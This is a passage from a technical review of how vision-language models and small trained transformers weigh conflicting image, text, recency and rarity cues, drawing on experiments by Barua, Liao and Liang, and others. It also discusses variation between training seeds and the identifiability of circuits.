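All the weights are below 1. Noise in the single-cue measurements would explain some of this, because it flattens the fitted slopes. When Barua and colleagues averaged the measurements in each cell before fitting, the image weights of the four main models rose to between 0.84 and 1.16. The text weights of Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash rose only to between 0.55 and 0.74. So these two models seem to favour the image mainly by discounting the text, and to give the image about as much weight as when it appears alone.

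The baseline could explain part of that discount. The text-only prompt contains no image, whereas even a blurred image occupies as many positions as a sharp one and competes with the passage for attention. Adding a blank image to the text-only prompt would separate the effect of having any image from the effect of having a conflicting one.

#### Following the text while weighting the image more

With intact inputs, the passage contributed more than the image in every model and on every dataset, by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8 in the four main models. The passage states its answer, while the model has to work out the image's answer. The text can therefore win even when the image has the larger weight, as these averages for Qwen3.5-4B show:

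| | DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone (D_text − D0) | +4.36 | +6.13 | +4.77 |
| Image alone (D_image − D0) | −3.03 | −3.01 | −1.65 |
| Text after weighting | +2.36 | +2.61 | +2.27 |
| Image after weighting | −2.48 | −2.28 | −1.17 |
| Question alone (D0) | +0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Predicted D | +0.05 | +0.18 | +1.00 |

On RealworldQA, the image's weight is about 1.5 times the text's, but the text provides almost three times as much evidence, and the model favours the text's answer by 1 logit. On DocVQA, the image and the text nearly cancel out.

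Graded conflict experiments help explain a disagreement in earlier research. Some studies described vision-language models as having "blind faith in text", while others found that they leaned towards images. Many of these studies measured only win rates. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026), for example, which Barua and colleagues cite among the reports of image-leaning models, uses the win rate as its main measure. By that measure, models that combine cues in the same way can appear to favour different sources if they differ in how much evidence they get from each.

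#### New kinds of damage

If the weights are a property of the model, they should stay the same when the experimenter weakens the cues in a different way. Barua and colleagues blacked out random pixels instead of blurring the image, and used a series of fluent passages, each supporting the answer less than the last, instead of replacing words. For a question about a brand of skis, the passages described a clearly visible brand name, then a faint one, then partial lettering, and the last gave no information about the brand.

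They measured the single-cue preferences again but kept the old weights. For the four main models, the old weights gave an R² of 0.68 to 0.85 on the new grid. Refitting changed R² by at most 0.021, and in three of the models the old weights did slightly better. Across all seven models and three datasets, refitting changed the ratio of the weights by less than 10%.

The weights don't transfer as well between datasets. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the text has 1.06 times the image's weight on scanned documents and 1.45 times on photographs. Like Zhang and colleagues' balance point, the weights describe how a model treats a particular kind of material.

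### Where the additive rule falls short

Gemma3-4B fits worst, with an R² of 0.61 on RealworldQA and 0.65 on VQAv2. The way Barua and colleagues measured its preferences may be partly responsible. Gemma is sensitive to the form of an answer and may write "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", so they had it continue from "The answer is". In a check on 90 examples with both cues present, this raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers from 0.00000003 to about 0.6. But they measured D0, the preference given the question alone, with a different opening, "Based on my prior knowledge, the answer is". The formula subtracts D0 from both single-cue preferences, so any effect of that wording ends up in both contributions.

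In three of the four main models, the weight on D0 stays close to the formula's assumed value when it is free to vary. In Qwen3.5-4B, it is only 0.53 to 0.66 of that value. A model's initial lean, which D0 measures, therefore does not always keep its full effect once evidence arrives.

Here D, too, only approximates the log-odds of the two answers. Answers such as invoice numbers take several tokens, and Barua and colleagues averaged the log-probability over the tokens so that long answers would not automatically score lower. They compared D with the models' choices on multiple-choice versions of the same prompts, after letting the models reason. In 20 to 25% of cases, swapping the option letters changed the answer. With those cases excluded, the choice matched the sign of D in 75 to 82% of cases, and in 82 to 94% for the third of prompts with the largest D.

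Some of the questions posed no real conflict for the model, because one of the inputs did not favour its intended answer even on its own. With intact inputs, the passage alone favoured the intended answer on 92 to 96% of questions, but the image alone did so on only 69 to 91%.

#### Changing the model's expectations

Barua and colleagues did not vary D0 independently, but Xie and Alanwar came close to doing so with photographs of objects in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana. They asked six models for the colour of "the banana" or of "the object", so that only the first wording raised the expectation that bananas are yellow. They also removed the colour from the photographs in steps.

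Naming the object lowered the probability of the colour in the image by 4 to 9 percentage points when the colour was strong, and by 2 to 9 points at intermediate levels. Relative to the probability without the name, the drop grew in five of the six models, from 6–12% with strong colour to 10–36% at the fourth level. Xie and Alanwar describe this as the expectation having more influence when the evidence is weaker.

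These results are compatible with a fixed contribution toward yellow, because a constant shift in log-odds would give the same pattern. If naming the banana always lowered the log-odds of the colour in the image by 0.4, a probability of 75% would fall to 67%, and one of 30% would fall to 22%. Both drops are 8 percentage points, but that is 11% of the first probability and 26% of the second.

### A second test with other models

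Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested the additive prediction separately in *The Illusion of Grounding*, using 2,000 questions about photographs and four models that Barua and colleagues had not tested. They paired each image with a false document and blurred the image at two levels, but did not use graded versions of the text. For the text-only measurement, they gave the model a blank grey image, which keeps the prompt layout the same.

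They also corrected the weights for measurement noise by asking each question with the two options in both orders and treating the results as repeated measurements. There was little noise to correct, since 97 to 99% of the variation in the single-cue measurements was consistent between the two orders.

The table gives the corrected weights, then the results of another experiment, in which Basavaraj and Chandel matched questions in pairs. In one question of a pair, the image might show a cat while the document mentions a dog, and in the other the animals are swapped.

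| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Follows the text both times | Follows the image both times | Gives the same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.78 | 0.63 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 18% | 47% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.61 | 0.90 | 15% | 52% | 33% |

The weights are again all below 1, even with the blank image and the correction for noise, so neither problem seems to fully explain why the weights are that low. Unweighted addition explains 35 to 56% of the variation in D, roughly as in Barua and colleagues' models. Basavaraj and Chandel did not compare addition with any selection rule, so their results show that the cues lose influence when combined, but not which rule combines them.

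The last column shows how much the offset matters. A model that answers "dog" to both questions of a pair has followed the text once and the image once. Under additive voting, this happens whenever its offset towards "dog" is larger than the difference between the two contributions. A test in one direction only would count about half of these cases as following the text, because only one of the two answers matches the document. Basavaraj and Chandel incorrectly write that it would have counted all of them.

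### When the answer is a number

Numerical estimates give another view of how models combine cues, because models can average them. Ma and colleagues gave their nine models text and image together, then compared the models' estimates with several averages of the estimates made from each cue alone. One average used equal weights, one used a single fitted weight, and one weighted each cue by the inverse of its variance, like the ideal observer in Ernst and Banks's experiment.

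GPT-5 Mini clearly fails to weight text and images ideally. When it estimated the distance between the two ends of a path, its error was about 0.01 from a written description and 0.2 from a drawing, where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If those errors are unbiased and independent, the ideal weight on the drawing is about 0.25%. The drawing still affected the model's estimates when it had both. This is also evidence against winner-take-all arbitration based on reliability, because a model that followed only the more reliable cue would have ignored the drawing.

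Other models adjusted better, and many gave the image less weight when Ma and colleagues blurred it in a task about the ratio of two line lengths. Llama-4 Maverick's combined estimates were more accurate than the reliability-weighted average of its single-cue estimates. A random forest also fitted the combined estimates better than a weighted average did, which Ma and colleagues see as a sign of non-linear integration.

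Additive voting in log-odds can occur even when no single weight fits the model's estimates. Suppose the text suggests 0.4 and the image suggests 0.6, each with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. Adding the log-probabilities of the two curves gives a combined estimate of 0.50 if the cues are equally precise, but 0.56 if the image has a quarter of the text's variance. If precision changes from trial to trial, so does the weight on each cue, even though the rule stays additive. A single weight would also fail to fit if the model switched between the cues.

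Xie and Alanwar observed exact copying of the text's midpoint, which looks more like a switch than a weighing of text against image. Clearer images did raise the image's average weight in all six models, but by only 11 to 82% of the increase expected from an ideal observer.

A model can write exactly the number given in the text even when the image has affected its computation, because it writes only its most likely answer. Suppose the text adds 4 logits to 0.40 and the image adds 3 to 0.50. A model that adds these cues and writes its most likely answer gives exactly 0.40, with no sign of the image. The probability of 0.50 would show whether the image still had an effect. If the model adds the cues, this probability should be higher than that of a number neither cue supports, even on trials where the model copies the text.

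## Recency against rarity in transformers trained from scratch

Most of the experiments so far used models that were already trained, so they couldn't show how training had shaped the weights. Ordinary text makes this hard to study because its cues usually agree. When a document corrects itself, for example, the new value tends to come later than the old one and to appear fewer times. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained small transformers on an artificial language in which these two cues agree in every document. They then tested how the models responded when the cues conflicted.

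### Swapping the counts

Each document is a list of 45 to 55 statements that give the values of various attributes. One value appears several times before a single statement replaces it, and the document ends by asking for the current value. The pairings change from one document to the next, so a model can't memorize them. This shortened example has three copies of the old value:

| | Training document | Edited document |
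|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | door colour red | door colour red |
| Statement 2 | lamp size small | lamp size small |
| Statement 3 | door colour red | door colour blue |
| Statement 4 | door colour red | door colour blue |
| Statement 5 | door colour blue | door colour blue |
| Statement 6 | cup shape round | cup shape round |
| Question | door colour? | door colour? |
| Latest value | blue | blue |
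| Rarest value | blue | red |

In the training document, "take the latest value" and "take the rarest value" both give "blue". The two rules agree on every training document, so training can't penalize one without penalizing the other. The edit keeps the earliest "red" and changes the other copies to "blue". This swaps the counts without changing the right answer, its position or the document's length.

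Let D be the log-odds of the old value (red) against the new one (blue). Liao and Liang measured how far the edit moves it:

Δ = D in the edited document − D in the original document

A positive Δ means that red gained by becoming the rarer value, and a negative Δ means that repetition helps a value. A model that uses only recency has a Δ of 0, because the counts don't affect its output.

Suppose that recency adds r logits to the latest value and rarity adds s logits to the rarest. Under additive voting, D moves from −r − s to −r + s, so Δ is 2s regardless of r. Under winner-take-all arbitration, D stays at −r if recency is stronger, and Δ is 0. If rarity is stronger, D moves from −s to +s and the model switches its answer to red. A clearly positive Δ in a document where the model still answers "blue" would therefore count against winner-take-all arbitration. Liao and Liang report Δ but not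 the two values of D behind it, so we can't use their figures to distinguish the two rules.

### Equal accuracy, different responses

Liao and Liang used five levels of repetition, from 3 to 16 copies of the old value, and five typical distances between the update and the question, from 2 to 16 statements. For each of the 25 combinations, they trained three models with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting parameters and the documents it trains on. All 75 models had 26 million parameters and reached at least 99.9% accuracy on ordinary documents.

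They then edited up to 400 new documents per model and recorded the share with a positive Δ, the sign that a rarity rule predicts. These are the results for five of the settings:

| Copies of the old value | Distance | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.098 | 0.477 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.126 | 0.972 | 0.270 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.781 | 0.175 | 0.967 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.977 | 0.469 | 0.969 |
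| 12 | 5 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

In 13 of the 25 settings, the positive share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. The standard error from testing a limited number of documents was only about 0.025, so someone who trained a single model could have confidently drawn a conclusion that did not hold for another seed.

The positive share ignores the size of Δ, which makes some of these differences look larger than they are. In the setting with the widest range, the model with a share of 0.098 had a median Δ of −0.02 logits, which changes the odds by about 2%. The counts therefore have almost no effect on that model, as under a recency rule. The model with a share of 0.977 had a median between 0.9 and 1.5 logits, so rarity has a clear effect only in the second model, although the shares suggest that the two follow opposite rules.

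The share can also hide differences in weight. In a follow-up experiment with shorter documents, three seeds agreed on the direction, with shares of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98, but their median Δ varied fourfold, at 0.34, 0.82 and 1.35 logits. Liao and Liang preferred the share because a few documents with a very large Δ can dominate the mean, and because the median becomes unreliable when the edit moves probability to values other than the two candidates. Estimating weights also requires the size of Δ.

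### When retrieval appears

The point at which models learned to look up the answer varied much less across seeds. Before that point, many models relied on a shortcut. Every statement takes up four tokens, so the answer's distance from the end of the document depends only on how many statements follow the update. If that number is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, a model that always copies the value from one fixed position is right a third of the time without using the question. In a preliminary setting with two copies of the old value, two models stalled at 32.5% accuracy, just below what this shortcut can achieve.

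Liao and Liang used a copy test to detect real retrieval. When a document repeats the colour of the door, a model can predict the repeated value only by finding the earlier statement about the door. In the models that stalled on the shortcut, accuracy on these repeats was below 5%. In all 75 main runs, accuracy jumped to above 95% between two evaluations 1,000 steps apart. To locate the change more precisely, they found the step at which the training loss fell fastest on a logarithmic time scale. The table gives the averages over the five distances, excluding three runs of seed 2 in which this method failed.

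| Copies of the old value | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 |
| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 | 400 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 375 |

More repetition made retrieval appear earlier in training in every seed, until the steps at which it appeared were too early to separate. A theorem in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) may explain why. In simplified transformers that learn to copy from the prompt, the training signal for copying is about b times as strong if the relevant pair appears b times among many irrelevant ones. In Liao and Liang's language the extra copies contain the outdated value, but the models train on every token, so each repeat still rewards looking up the earlier statement.

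### Checking that a pathway exists

Measuring Δ before retrieval appears gives misleading results, because the model can't yet look up any value and so has no recency or rarity rule to measure. In 32 of the 75 runs, Δ was positive on fewer than 20% of documents at the last reading before that point. One model, trained with 16 copies at the shortest distance, had a Δ of −3.36 logits, with only 1% of documents positive. Such readings can be mistaken for a strong preference for the majority value, similar to the effects of repetition in deployed models.

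The shortcut may explain the negative sign. In the worked example, a model that always copies the third value from the end would change its answer from red to blue after the edit, so its Δ would be strongly negative even though it ignored the counts. Liao and Liang couldn't confirm this explanation because they didn't know which position each model copied from.

The paper describes the 32 readings as reversals, but that is probably too strong for some of them. By the end of training, 14 of the 75 models still had a positive share below one half, so the number of true reversals could be as low as 18.

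For this reason, Liao and Liang reported Δ only for models that had passed the copy test. Passing doesn't guarantee a stable reading, however. One model with 3 copies at distance 3 passed at step 5,000, and its positive share was 0.23 at step 6,000, 0.34 at step 10,000 and 0.86 at step 12,000. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the change was not visible in the training loss. In a follow-up experiment, another model passed the copy test while answering only 13% of the questions correctly.

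The copy test also can't show that a model has a pathway for rarity, since a model that uses only recency would pass it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues used a more direct check in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). They trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant to copy from the prompt and another meant to answer from memory. Before mapping any circuits, they removed groups of components and confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups in six of the models. The corresponding check in Liao and Liang's models would be to look for components whose removal brings Δ to zero without reducing accuracy on ordinary documents.

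### What the training data decide

Liao and Liang conclude that the corpus "fixes when a mechanism appears, not which one". They argue that recency and rarity fit the training documents equally well, so nothing in the data favors one over the other. In support, they note that the readings vary more when more of the training process changes. The positive share typically varied by 0.07 (one standard deviation) between checkpoints of the same run, while doubling the training schedule moved it by up to 0.55 and changing the seed by up to 0.88.

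But two rules that fit equally well need not be equally likely to emerge. With 12 copies of the old value, all three seeds had positive shares of at least 0.95 in four of the five settings. Averaged over seeds and distances, the positive share rose from 0.48 with 3 copies to 0.96 with 12, then fell to 0.88 with 16. So the data seem to influence which cue a model uses, though much still depends on chance.

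The edit is also larger when there are more copies, so that rise doesn't show that repetition increases the weight of rarity. At the shortest distance, the edit rewrites fewer than two statements on average in the 3-copy setting and about eight in the 16-copy setting. A model with the same weight per copy in both settings would have a larger Δ in the 16-copy setting. Documents with more copies also mention fewer distinct attributes. When Liao and Liang shortened the 8-copy documents until they mentioned as few attributes as the 16-copy ones, the positive shares rose from between 0.45 and 0.76 to at least 0.95, even though the number of copies fell.

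They found that repetition had a more consistent effect within single models. The number of copies of the old value varies even within one setting, because some fall outside the document and are lost. In 65 of the 75 runs, documents with more copies moved Δ further in the direction the model already leaned. One model's median Δ went from +1.35 to +2.27 logits, and another's from −0.07 to −0.12. Any model that responds gradually to counts should behave this way. So the models do respond to the amount of repetition, but the size and even the sign of the response depend on the seed.

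*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) gives a clearer case of training data determining which of two rules a model learns when both fit the task. It trained transformers to turn statements into questions. A model could do this to "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one, since both are "does", and the two rules agreed on every other example of the task too. The training data also included sentences that the model only had to repeat. When none of these had a clause interrupting the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", none of the 50 seeds learned to move the main auxiliary. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. With a mixture, some models settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and some kept switching during training.

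#### The missing comparison

Liao and Liang did not train any models on documents where recency and rarity disagree, so the seeds may differ for another reason, such as how each model handles unfamiliar input. Every edited document states the right answer more than once before the question, which no training document does.

Theory suggests what disagreement in training would do. Musat and colleagues considered a memorized pairing that competes with copying from the prompt. Once the model has memorized the common pairs, copying receives only this fraction of its original training signal:

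f_r + (1 − f_r)·f_v

Here f_r is the share of questions about rare words, which the model can't memorize, and f_v is the share of the remaining questions for which the prompt contradicts the memorized pair. If both are 10%, copying receives 19% of the signal. Copying takes longer to form, but training continues to reinforce it on the questions that memorization gets wrong.

An experimenter could add a small proportion of training documents in which the new value appears more often than the old one. Training would then penalize the rarity rule, and if agreement between the cues caused the variation, Δ should approach zero in every seed. The size of Δ would matter because, near zero, tiny differences could still produce very different positive shares.

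Liao and Liang also tried to test their explanation by measuring the loss directly. As they expected, the loss changed very little when they adjusted the parameters to trade one rule for the other. But it changed just as little for seven other measurements built in the same way, including two that training does constrain, so they drew no conclusion from the test.

Longer training might also reduce the disagreement. Liao and Liang repeated five runs with a schedule of 32,000 steps instead of 16,000. The positive share rose substantially in three of them (from 0.35 to 0.91, 0.45 to 0.98, and 0.47 to 0.79) and hardly changed in the other two. However, in the three settings with the widest ranges, the seeds showed no clear sign of converging during the second half of the original schedule.

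The experiment covers one small architecture and one artificial language. Models with 4 or 12 layers instead of 8 still learned retrieval sooner with more repetition, but their positive shares varied about as much as they did between seeds. Cutting the initial scale of the attention scores to a quarter prevented retrieval from forming within 16,000 steps in one of the two settings tested.

### How far a weight generalizes

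Testing more prompts makes an estimate more precise for one trained model, but says nothing about how much the next training run would differ. If an experimenter averages over K runs with n documents each,

(standard error)² = (variance between runs)/K + (variance within a run)/(K·n)

In the setting with shares of 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, the standard deviation between runs is 0.44. A single run therefore estimates the mean share for the setting with a standard error of about 0.44, and testing 40,000 documents instead of 400 would hardly reduce it. Averaging the three runs gives 0.52 with a standard error of 0.25, but two of the three models are far from that average.

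A single training run is enough to predict how one deployed model will behave, but comparisons between model sizes or training sets are more vulnerable to chance variation between runs. In the capital-city experiment, for example, the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters followed the false statement less often than the models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion. With only one training run per size, this difference could be due to size or to the seed.

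Models trained on ordinary text also differ between seeds. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues released nine additional training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but on two sets of science questions the models agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably comes from small models guessing, and the study didn't test which cues the models used. Measuring D on the capital-city prompts for all ten versions of one size would show how much the weights vary.

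#### Weights for particular heads

Weights assigned to particular attention heads may be even harder to generalize. Musat and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer to copy from its prompt. The task needs two heads in different layers, so any of three pairs could perform it. The starting parameters determined which pair formed, and small differences in them sometimes changed the outcome abruptly. Scaling the same head could therefore have a large effect in one training run and almost none in another.

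Even one trained model may contain several candidates. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two sets of connections in GPT-2, and with all connections outside either set removed, the model still picked the right one of two names with 100% accuracy. Each set contained about 4% of the model's connections, and the two shared only 96 of their 2,351 combined connections. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. But they found these sets by optimizing for low overlap, and a set that can do the task alone may contribute less when the rest of the network is active.

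Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* that several explanations can fit the same small network equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but those found with rare words generally worked on common words, and vice versa. Finding different heads for two cues is therefore weak evidence of two pathways until the experimenter has tested each set of heads on the other cue.

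*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident. Models are least sure near the crossover point, so heads identified there need checking on prompts where one cue clearly outweighs the other.
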